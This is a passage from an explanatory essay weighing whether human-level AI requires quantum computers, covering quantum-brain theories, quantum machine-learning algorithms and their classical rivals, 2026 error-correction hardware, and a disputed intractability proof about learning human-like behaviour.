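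Even if every step works, it is unclear what the spins would compute. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) assumes that Fisher is right and works out which operations Posner molecules could perform in principle. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) concludes that the process might change reaction rates in an otherwise classical brain but could "hardly provide anything like quantum computing". Fisher uses "quantum cognition" for any process in which spins affect how readily neurons fire and signal, which could include a process that adds only noise.

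### Light, anaesthesia and collapse

Three recent experiments feature in arguments for or against Orch OR. The first concerns tubulin, which contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In 2024, Nathan Babcock and colleagues calculated that over 100,000 tryptophans in a microtubule could absorb light together and so emit it faster than they would separately, a quantum effect called superradiance. In their measurements, the share of absorbed light that tubulin re-emitted rose from about 11 percent in separate molecules to about 18 percent in microtubules, as they had predicted.

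The experiment shows that a quantum effect can survive at ordinary temperatures in a structure that brain cells contain. But the protein was in solution, not in a living neuron, the light came from a lamp, and nothing in the experiment stored or processed information for a neuron. The fastest emission the researchers calculated takes a few tenths of a trillionth of a second, billions of times shorter than a spike. They also calculated much longer-lived states that emit almost no light, which could matter more if cells use them.

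Also in 2024, Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues tested whether microtubules play a part in anaesthesia. They injected rats with epothilone B, a drug that binds to and stabilises microtubules, and then gave the rats the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. They counted a rat as unconscious when it could no longer turn itself upright. The treated rats took 69 seconds longer on average to become unconscious, a large effect compared with the variation between measurements. The researchers checked that the rats had not built up a tolerance to the gas.

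This result fits Orch OR's prediction that anaesthetics work by disturbing quantum states in microtubules, but it also fits classical explanations. Neurons use microtubules to move materials to their synapses, so a drug that changes microtubules could alter how neurons signal. Litt and colleagues noted in 2006 that every general anaesthetic in use acts on ion channels at synapses, which explains much of what these drugs do without quantum computation. The rat experiment measured how quickly the animals lost consciousness. It didn't measure a quantum state or test whether microtubules made the rats better at any task.

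The third experiment tested the physics. In some theories in which gravity makes quantum states collapse, each collapse gives charged particles a small kick, which makes them emit radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for that radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under an Italian mountain that blocks most cosmic rays. In about two months of data, published in 2020, they found no significant excess of radiation.

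The theory predicts stronger collapse and more radiation when the mass of each particle is spread over a smaller distance. The simplest version sets this distance to the natural spread of a nucleus in the crystal, about 0.05 × 10^-10 metres. The experiment found no such radiation, so the distance must be at least 0.54 × 10^-10 metres, more than ten times as large, which rules out the simplest version.

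This is a difficulty for Orch OR, because the half-second lifetime for a billion tubulin molecules is based on the assumption that their mass is concentrated in nuclei, which are thousands of times smaller still. In 2022, several of the same physicists applied the limit to Orch OR and judged the simplest version highly implausible. Penrose can reply that his theory doesn't predict this radiation. That reply would protect the theory from the experiment but leave it without a full description of how collapse happens.

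These results make some proposals more or less plausible as accounts of consciousness, but none of the results shows an animal or a person using quantum computation to solve a problem.

### Chapman's argument from chemistry

The second quantum claim is that strong AI probably needs a quantum computer, even if the brain isn't one. Peter Chapman, then the head of IonQ, made it in 2020 in VentureBeat's *IonQ CEO Peter Chapman on how quantum computing will change the future*. He wrote that the brain is an electrochemical computer instead of an electrical one, and that today's machines can't simulate the chemical interactions across a neuron's dendrites, axon and synapses. He said they still couldn't after a million years of Moore's law, the trend for chips to double in capacity about every two years. To support his claim, he quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that a simulation of nature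 had better be quantum mechanical.

Chapman had become IonQ's chief executive the year before (Hackett, 2019, *Amazon Prime Boss Named CEO of Google-Backed Quantum Computing Startup*), so he had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But he told VentureBeat that his hopes for strong AI were one of the reasons he joined, and that IonQ was not working on AI. According to GeekWire, he had earlier worked for Ray Kurzweil and believed that quantum computers were the only path to human-like AI. His interest is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to reject it.

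Taken literally, his claim about simulation is correct. The computation needed for an exact quantum simulation roughly doubles with each additional particle that has two possible states. A million years of Moore's law would yield about 500,000 doublings, enough to add 500,000 such particles, but the head of a single dendritic spine contains billions of molecules. Even a quantum computer would need at least one qubit for each particle, so it would need billions of qubits to simulate one synapse exactly.

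A classical program can predict what a synapse does without simulating the exact quantum state of each molecule. When thousands of molecules take part in a reaction, their concentrations usually describe the result well enough. When only a few take part, the program can represent the uncertainty with random numbers. Neuroscientists have used classical equations to simulate the electrical behaviour of neurons for decades. Leaving out the exact quantum states would be a serious omission only if the neuron's signals depended on them.

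The argument also has an unstated premise, that a machine must simulate the brain's molecules to match the brain's abilities. Litt and colleagues use bird flight to explain why this is doubtful. The bonds between atoms determine how stiff a feather is, but we can explain how a bird flies from the shape, stiffness and strength of its wings, without mentioning atoms. They think thought is likewise best explained at the level of patterns of neural activity.

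Experiments support them at least in part. The fly-brain model by Shiu and colleagues doesn't simulate molecules, but it correctly predicted neurons that trigger feeding. Language models imitate neurons even less closely. Chapman wrote in May 2020 that artificial neural networks had had "very limited success". That was harsh then, and it is untenable now that such networks write software and solve research-level problems in mathematics.

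A defender of Chapman's conclusion could argue that chemistry may explain why today's models still lack some human abilities, such as learning for years on the job. Chemical processes certainly matter to learning in the brain, but a designer could start copying their effect by using the rule for how they strengthen or weaken a synapse. To support Chapman's conclusion, someone would have to find an ability that depends on the quantum details of the molecules and that no simpler rule reproduces.

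### From a quantum brain to quantum AI

Even if Fisher or Penrose and Hameroff were right and neurons did use entangled states to think, AI might not need quantum hardware. The brain's method might be only one way to get the result, just as a person and an electronic calculator can reach the same sum by different methods. And if the brain used only a few dozen qubits at a time, a classical computer could simulate them directly.

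Quantum computation might also bring little benefit for problems of the size the brain deals with. Litt and colleagues compare a method that takes 9,000 × n^7 steps on a problem of size n with one that takes 2^n. The second is far slower on large problems but faster for every size from 2 to 53. A quantum algorithm that is much faster on enormous problems might likewise make no difference to a person planning a journey.

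To show that AI needs a quantum computer, someone would have to name a task that people can do but every classical method is too slow to do. Factoring very large numbers is the best-known candidate for a task beyond classical computers, but people can't do it either.

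## What a quantum computer could add to a brain-sized network

Eight racks of ordinary chips could store and run a network the size of the brain, so the last quantum claim, that classical machines can't, is wrong as stated. But a quantum computer seems able to store such a network in far less hardware, and might train or run it faster. If so, it would be useful for AI, but AI might still reach human level without it.

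### The case for 47 qubits

Describing the joint state of n qubits takes 2^n complex numbers, called amplitudes. Two qubits have four of them, one for each possible result of a measurement (00, 01, 10 and 11), and the squared size of each amplitude is the probability of that result. Every extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. For 47 qubits it is

2^47 ≈ 1.4 × 10^14

which is about the number of synapses in the neocortex.

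*The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) counts this among the first enticing facts in quantum computing textbooks, because it suggests an exponential advantage in storing information. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, add that a quantum computer can update all 2^n values in a single step. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. A network of the brain's size has about 10^14 adjustable values.
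2. The state of 47 qubits has that many amplitudes, and one operation can change them all.
3. A classical computer needs memory for every value and a separate operation to update each one.
4. Therefore only quantum hardware can practically run networks of this size, or much larger ones.

A chip with 120 qubits has about 10^36 amplitudes, far more than the total number of synapses in everyone alive. If human-level AI only required as many amplitudes as the brain has synapses, it would already exist.

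### Why the amplitudes are not a memory

Nobody can read the amplitudes, because measuring 47 qubits gives one string of 47 zeros and ones and destroys the superposition. Holevo's bound, a theorem from 1973, limits n qubits to delivering at most n bits of stored classical information, whatever the measurement. A user can therefore retrieve less than six bytes from 47 qubits, while 2^47 ordinary parameters at one byte each hold 140 terabytes.

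Storing a network's parameters reliably in a quantum memory would take nearly one qubit per bit, even though the network never has to reveal them all at once. A language model only has to choose the next token, and a choice among 100,000 tokens is worth about 17 bits. In 1999 the computer scientist Ashwin Nayak proved that if a user wants to recover any one of N stored bits with 99 percent reliability, without saying in advance which one, the memory needs at least 0.92 × N qubits. Storing 1.4 × 10^14 one-byte values in this way would take about 10^15 qubits.

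Loading the values is just as hard. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, point out that each quantum gate (a basic operation on one or a few qubits) has only a fixed number of adjustable settings. Setting 2^47 amplitudes to arbitrary values therefore takes on the order of 2^47 gates. At a million a second:

1.4 × 10^14 / 10^6 = 1.4 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 4.5 years

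The first measurement destroys the state, and nobody can copy it beforehand, so getting a second answer would take another four and a half years of loading.

A short circuit can quickly reach a state with 10^14 different amplitudes, but those amplitudes can't all be set independently. A general two-qubit gate has 15 adjustable settings, so a circuit of 7,500 gates has at most about 110,000, which determine all the amplitudes. That may be enough for a regular pattern, as in the model of the fly's visual system, but it leaves little room for what a person learns in a lifetime.

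The single-step update has the same limitation. A gate on one qubit acts on the amplitudes in separate pairs and changes every pair by the same rule, but gradient descent has to move each parameter by its own amount.

Classical computers can also simulate the quantum computer in this argument. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the full state of 47 qubits takes about 2.3 petabytes, and the supercomputer LineShine has 13. Simulation becomes impossible with a few more qubits, which is why quantum computers are interesting. But that limit depends on the size of supercomputers, not on the number of synapses in a brain.

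### Solving equations with few qubits

Although the amplitudes can't serve as a general memory, a quantum algorithm may still use them to reach a short answer quickly. The best-known example is HHL, an algorithm for solving linear equations that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. It finds the x that satisfies Ax = b, where A is a table of known numbers and b is a list of them. Under the right conditions, its running time grows with the logarithm of the number of unknowns instead of the number itself. If a classical algorithm could do the same general task efficiently, classical computers could efficiently simulate all quantum ones, which hardly any expert expects.

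Much of machine learning is arithmetic with large tables, so HHL inspired hundreds of further proposals. In 2015, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out the conditions that these proposals tended to leave in the small print:

- The computer must be able to load b into a quantum state quickly.
- It must be able to apply A quickly, for example because nearly all the entries of A are zero.
- A must be well-conditioned, meaning that small changes in b don't cause enormous changes in x.
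- The user must be satisfied with a few facts about x, because the answer is a quantum state and reading all of it would take as long as a classical solution.

Zhao and colleagues give an example that could meet the last condition. In a power grid with a huge number of nodes, x is the list of currents, and an engineer may want only the total heat that certain components give off. Training a network fits the conditions less well. The developer wants every updated parameter, the weight tables of a language model have few zeros, and the equations that arise in training are often badly conditioned. Quantum operations are also linear, so they can't directly apply the function f that each artificial unit applies to its total, and imitating it takes extra computation.

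The usual answer to the loading problem is quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored values in superposition. Spiropulu and Neven describe a proposed algorithm that uses QRAM to train certain wide and deep neural networks. If a network has about as many weights as there are training examples, classical training takes a number of steps proportional to t × n², where n is the number of examples and t is the number of passes over them. For the quantum algorithm, the number would be proportional to n + t × log n. For one pass over a trillion examples, that would reduce the number of steps from about 10^24 to about 10^12, nearly all of them for loading the data once.

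That would be a huge saving, but large-scale QRAM doesn't exist, and Spiropulu and Neven call it an open question whether anyone can make it reliable at an acceptable cost. In the standard designs, the number of components also grows in proportion to the number of stored values, so a QRAM for 10^14 values would itself be a brain-sized machine made of quantum parts. Zhao and colleagues note that the classical processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the original problem directly.

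### Tang's classical algorithms

Some of the promised speed-ups turned out not to need quantum hardware. Shops and streaming services use incomplete tables of customers and products to predict which products a customer will like. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash found a quantum algorithm for this that was exponentially faster than any known classical one. Two years later, Ewin Tang, a student of Aaronson's, found a classical algorithm that removed the exponential advantage. Aaronson announced the result in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*, calling it striking.

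The quantum algorithm requires the data to be already stored in a tree structure that lets it quickly prepare a quantum state. Measuring that state picks each entry with probability proportional to the square of its size. Tang noticed that a classical program can use the same tree to pick entries with the same probabilities.

The method works because people's tastes follow a few patterns, which makes the table "low-rank". Tang explains that many proposals for quantum machine learning need this property, because without it the signal in the quantum state would be too faint to read out. But a signal that strong also shows up in a very small sample of the data, which a classical computer can analyse. In 2021, Tang used similar reasoning against a quantum algorithm for finding the main directions of variation in a dataset. dleykam (2021) concluded in *a setback for quantum machine learning* that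 claimed speed-ups should be compared with a classical algorithm that has comparable access to the data.

Tang's algorithms don't refute HHL, which works on tables that are far from low-rank. They can also be slow in practice, because their running time grows steeply with the number of patterns and the accuracy required. But they show that if a quantum algorithm is faster than today's best classical one, that is weak evidence that the task needs a quantum computer.

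### Search and the price of slow operations

Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm gives a speed-up that classical computers provably can't match. Suppose a program can check whether a guess is right but gives no hint about where to look. With N possible guesses, a classical search takes on the order of N checks. Grover's algorithm starts with all the guesses in superposition, and each step moves some amplitude from the wrong guesses to the right one. After about 0.8 × √N steps, a measurement will probably give the right answer. A search through 10^14 possibilities therefore takes about 8 million steps.

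But each step is slow. Suppose that a quantum computer manages a million operations a second and an AI chip 10^15, and that checking one guess takes k operations on either machine. Leaving out the factor of 0.8, the two finish together when

N × k / 10^15 = √N × k / 10^6

which gives √N = 10^9. At that size, both machines need 1,000 × k seconds. If a check takes 1,000 operations, the quantum computer starts to win after 12 days, but if it takes a million, that happens only after 32 years. Running Kimi K3 for a single token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, and a search that used it to check each guess would have to last more than six million years.

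This calculation favors the quantum computer, because one arithmetic operation takes many quantum gates. Ten thousand classical chips can also split the search and finish 10,000 times sooner than one, while 10,000 quantum computers running Grover's algorithm would finish only 100 times sooner. In 2023, Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer more carefully compared one current chip with an optimistic future quantum computer with 10,000 error-corrected qubits. They concluded that a quadratic speed-up like Grover's is not enough for practical use, and that a quantum algorithm would need at least a cubic or quartic speed-up to beat the chip on a computation lasting two weeks or less.

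Gradient descent trains a neural network by following the slope of the error, so training isn't a blind search. Grover's algorithm might help an AI system with a hard puzzle that has no such slope to follow, but it is a poor replacement for gradient descent.

### Trainable quantum circuits

Another approach is to make the network itself quantum. In a trainable quantum circuit, gates rotate qubits by adjustable angles, which serve as the circuit's parameters. A classical computer runs the circuit many times, averages the measurements, and changes the angles to reduce the error.

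In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that in large random circuits the slope is almost zero nearly everywhere, so training has no direction to follow. With n qubits, the slope typically shrinks as 2^(−n/2), which is about 8 × 10^-8 for 47 qubits. The random error in an average of M samples is about 1/√M, so detecting a slope that small takes about 10^14 samples. IT-Online's *IBM's Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (2026) reports that IBM's newest processor delivers up to 100,000 samples a second. At that speed, detecting the slope for a single angle would take about 45 years.

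Training many parameters also takes a long time, even when the slopes are large. Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the parameters of a classical network in about the time of a few ordinary runs. The usual method for quantum circuits needs at least two separate runs for each angle, so one training step with 10^14 angles would take over 60 years on the same processor.

Designers can avoid the vanishing slopes by restricting the circuit, for example by keeping it shallow or building in a symmetry. In 2023, Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued that such restrictions usually remove the advantage over a classical computer. The known ways to guarantee useful slopes confine the computation to a small part of the space of possible states, and a classical computer can often simulate that part, sometimes after a quantum computer has supplied some initial measurements. They describe this pattern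 in many cases but don't prove it for every circuit, and they acknowledge that there may be exceptions, such as circuits with cleverly chosen starting angles.

Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues reported an exception in 2025. They designed circuits that are easy to train but that classical computers probably can't simulate, and ran some on a 68-qubit processor. The circuits learned to produce patterns of zeros and ones that no classical model is likely to reproduce. But those patterns came from other quantum circuits, and nobody has found similar ones in language or pictures.

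On more ordinary data, quantum models have so far done no better than simple classical ones. In 2024, Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld compared 12 popular quantum models with standard classical methods on 160 small datasets, and the classical methods did better overall. Removing entanglement from the quantum models often left their results as good or better, so whatever made them work was probably not quantum. The models had at most 18 qubits and ran on classical simulators, so larger ones could perform differently. All three researchers worked at Xanadu, a company that builds quantum computers and had no obvious interest in a negative result.

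### Spiropulu and Neven's case for quantum AI

Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven, who founded Google's quantum computing laboratory, argue that AI and quantum computing will merge. They admit that nobody yet knows whether the theoretical advantages of quantum machine learning matter in practice. They compare quantum machine learning with classical neural networks, which worked in experiments long before anyone could explain why. Testing quantum models on usefully large datasets will require larger quantum computers.

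Spiropulu and Neven's most convincing examples are about nature at small scales. As a molecule grows, exact calculations of how its electrons behave soon take too long on a classical computer. A quantum computer could do many of these calculations, and an ordinary neural network could train on the results. Spiropulu and Neven liken the quantum computer to a programmable laboratory for experiments that are otherwise difficult or impossible. The trained network could still run on classical chips.

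Quantum computers also have a proven advantage when the data are quantum. A classical learner has to measure each quantum state as it arrives and loses most of the information in it. A quantum computer can store several states and process them together. Spiropulu and Neven cite a 2022 experiment in which this let a machine learn some properties from exponentially fewer examples. This advantage could be valuable for future sensors, but people's eyes and ears don't send superpositions to the brain, so a machine could match their senses without it.

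For classical data, the clearest older result comes from Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme. In 2021 they constructed a set of labelled numbers that a quantum computer can learn to classify. If the discrete logarithm problem from cryptography is as hard as experts think, an efficient classical learner can do no better than guess, because the labels look random to anyone who can't solve that problem. People would fail at the task too, so the result is evidence that quantum learning can be more powerful in general, but not that human-level AI needs it.

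Other examples in the essay are also about exceeding human ability. Spiropulu and Neven say that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours. They think it plausible that quantum AI will one day beat purely classical AI at chess or Go, but classical programs already beat every human player at both. They predict that AI will have become quantum AI by around the middle of the century, when the field turns a hundred. Their most fundamental reason is that the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest form of computation that physics allows. This may well be right, but it concerns the best possible AI, which could come long after human-level AI.

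### Learning from data too large to store

Neven also co-wrote the strongest result so far for ordinary data, a study by Zhao and colleagues. They consider a machine that sees one random sample at a time and has too little memory to keep them all. They prove that a small quantum computer can sort items into two classes, find the main direction of variation in a dataset, or answer questions about a large set of linear equations. For a problem of size N, the number of qubits it needs grows only as a power of log N. A classical machine that sees about as many samples can't do these tasks in general if its memory grows no faster than N^0.99. The proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

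Their method, quantum oracle sketching, puts the data into a quantum state without storing them. Suppose that each item x from 1 to N has a label f(x), which is 0 or 1. The program sees M random samples, and each time x turns up with the label 1, it rotates the amplitude for x by a small angle, πN/M. Each item turns up about M/N times, so the total rotation for x is about

(M/N) × (πN/M) × f(x) = π × f(x)

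After the computer has processed all the samples, only the amplitudes of items labelled 1 have changed sign. The quantum algorithm can now use the labels in superposition, even though the computer discarded each sample after using it. A limited number of measurements then produces a small classical model that can classify new items. This respects Holevo's bound because the model contains only what the task requires, not the original data.

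Zhao and colleagues estimate from classical simulations on film reviews and gene activity in single cells that fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits could replace 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers. They compared their method with general-purpose classical methods, not programs tuned to each dataset. Their proof that classical machines fail relies on specially constructed hard cases, so real data might be easier for those machines.

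The quantum computer's advantage is that it needs less memory. It still has to process about N samples, and Zhao and colleagues say that a classical machine with memory proportional to N has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice. With N at 1.4 × 10^14 and an error of 10 percent, using the labels even once takes on the order of 10^15 updates, or about 45 years at a million updates a second.

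Developers of language models already have enough memory to store their training data. A training text of 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, at four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, less than half of what a network with one parameter per synapse would need for its parameters. A lifetime of visual input, at the earlier estimate of 3 × 10^12 tokens, would take up even less. The result matters more for data sources such as particle colliders and sky surveys, which can produce more data than anyone can store. It covers fairly simple kinds of learning, and nobody has shown that the method could train anything like a language model.

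A later paper, *Four Ways to Stream* (2026), adds up phases in a similar way in a setting where requests for answers arrive in the middle of the data, so the computer must always have a finished state ready while it builds the next. Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, tried the method on a task that present machines might manage, finding related DNA sequences. It needed relatively few samples, but the circuits were still too long for current devices, because an update that changes one amplitude can involve every qubit and so expand into many gates. Today's quantum computers also generally can't take in new data during a run, so Markidis had to prepare the circuits in advance, which gives up the proven memory advantage.

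### Quantum computers in late 2026

Developers have made fast progress in correcting errors, which used to be the main reason to doubt that large quantum computers were possible. An error-corrected group of physical qubits acts as one "logical" qubit. In October 2026, Quantinuum reported that a logical qubit on its 98-qubit Helios machine failed about five times per million rounds of error checking. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* compares this with 772 failures per million on Google's 105-qubit Willow chip.

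The record is only for storing information. For computing, The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports about seven errors per 100,000 uses of a simple operation between two logical qubits. Each logical qubit in the record test used up to 37 physical qubits, so Helios has room for only two logical qubits at that level of protection. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion.

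IBM has run more logical qubits with weaker protection. In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a computation with 70 logical qubits and 2,415 operations between pairs of them. It took 15 minutes, and IBM says leading classical methods would take infeasibly long. The task, producing random samples from a circuit chosen to be hard to simulate, has no known use in AI. Zhao's method needs fewer than 70 logical qubits for film reviews. But for a dataset with a million samples, it would need at least a million updates, over 400 times as many operations as IBM ran.

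The companies' plans would close that gap. QuEra (2026) expects its Libra machine to perform about a million reliable operations in 2028, and a successor to perform a billion soon afterwards. IBM plans an error-correcting machine called Starling for 2029 and a larger one, Blue Jay, for 2033, according to Herald Business' *The wires, not the qubits, were holding quantum computers back*. The table compares the number of operations expected from some of these machines with the number needed to load 2^47 arbitrary values.

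| Machine or task | Date | Qubits | Operations in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Nighthawk r2 | September 2026 | 120 physical | 7,500 |
| IBM Nighthawk r3 | Planned | 520 physical | 10,000 |
| QuEra Libra | Planned for 2028 | Not stated | About 10^6 |
| QuEra's next system | Planned for 2028–2029 | Over 1,000 logical | About 10^9 |
| Loading 2^47 values | – | 47 logical | About 10^14 |

The figures for IBM's Nighthawk chips describe operations without full error correction, and those for QuEra are the company's own targets. Even if QuEra meets them, its larger machine will fall short of the figure in the last row by a factor of about 140,000. An AI chip does a billion arithmetic operations in a millionth of a second, so the quantum machine will be worth using only for problems where a quantum algorithm takes far fewer steps. Simulating molecules is one such problem, but running a large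 language model isn't known to be.

### Whether learning to think like a person is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that no practical amount of computing can produce human-like thought by learning from data. This could make classical AI look hopeless and so seem to favour quantum computers. They call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. As an intractable problem grows, the time to solve it soon exceeds the age of the universe.

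Their proof imagines an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that does somewhat better than chance:

probability that A's behaviour suits the situation ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that a person might show in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a small margin. Beating random guessing by ε is a very low standard for human-like AI. This makes the claim stronger, because if even that is intractable, real human-like AI should be harder.

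The proof then connects this task to a known one, which is to decide from examples whether a short program predicts their source perfectly or no short program does much better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Deciding which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. The engineer's learning method could decide it, because it would beat chance in the first case and fail to in the second. So the method can't be efficient unless every problem in that family can be solved efficiently.

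Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the sun will die before machine learning creates human-level AI. They call today's systems "decoys" that may imitate people on limited tasks but can't in general.

The main reply is that the proof covers the wrong problem. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the proof requires the engineer's method to work for examples from almost any source that a computer could efficiently sample. Some of those sources are effectively codes that nobody can break. Human behaviour is only one source, and it has a lot of structure. For example, chess players' moves obey the rules of chess. Showing that no method can learn all of these sources therefore doesn't rule out a method that learns human behaviour.

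Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. If the word "behaviour" in the proof is replaced by "label", the proof implies that a computer can't learn to tell light pictures from dark ones, which computers learn easily. A learning method succeeds when its built-in assumptions suit its data, as the assumptions built into image networks suit photographs.

This objection shows that the theorem fails as a proof about human-like AI but, as Guerzhoy says, it doesn't show that such AI is possible. Van Rooij and colleagues can still fairly ask which structure in human behaviour makes it learnable, and nobody can yet describe that structure precisely. Neerlandistiek (2024) summarises the theorem more cautiously than the original abstract does. It says the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", which is a much easier claim to accept.

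Quantum computers would offer little help even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour, because experts don't expect them to solve NP-hard problems efficiently. A quantum computer can hold all the possible answers in superposition, but a measurement returns only one of them, usually a wrong one. In 1997, Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that when a problem has no structure to exploit, a quantum algorithm needs at least roughly the square root of the number of possibilities in steps. Grover's algorithm achieves this, but for a problem with 2^200 possibilities it would still take about 2^100 steps, or 4 × 10^16 years at a million steps a second. Quantum computers can factor numbers efficiently because factoring has a hidden regularity that they can detect, but most experts don't think factoring is NP-hard.

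Nobody has ruled out a fast algorithm for NP-hard problems on either quantum or classical computers. The intractability argument would support quantum AI only if someone showed that human behaviour contains a pattern that quantum computers can learn and classical ones can't, like the pattern in the numbers that Liu and colleagues constructed. Children learn to behave like people without any known help from quantum computation, so there is no particular reason to expect such a pattern.
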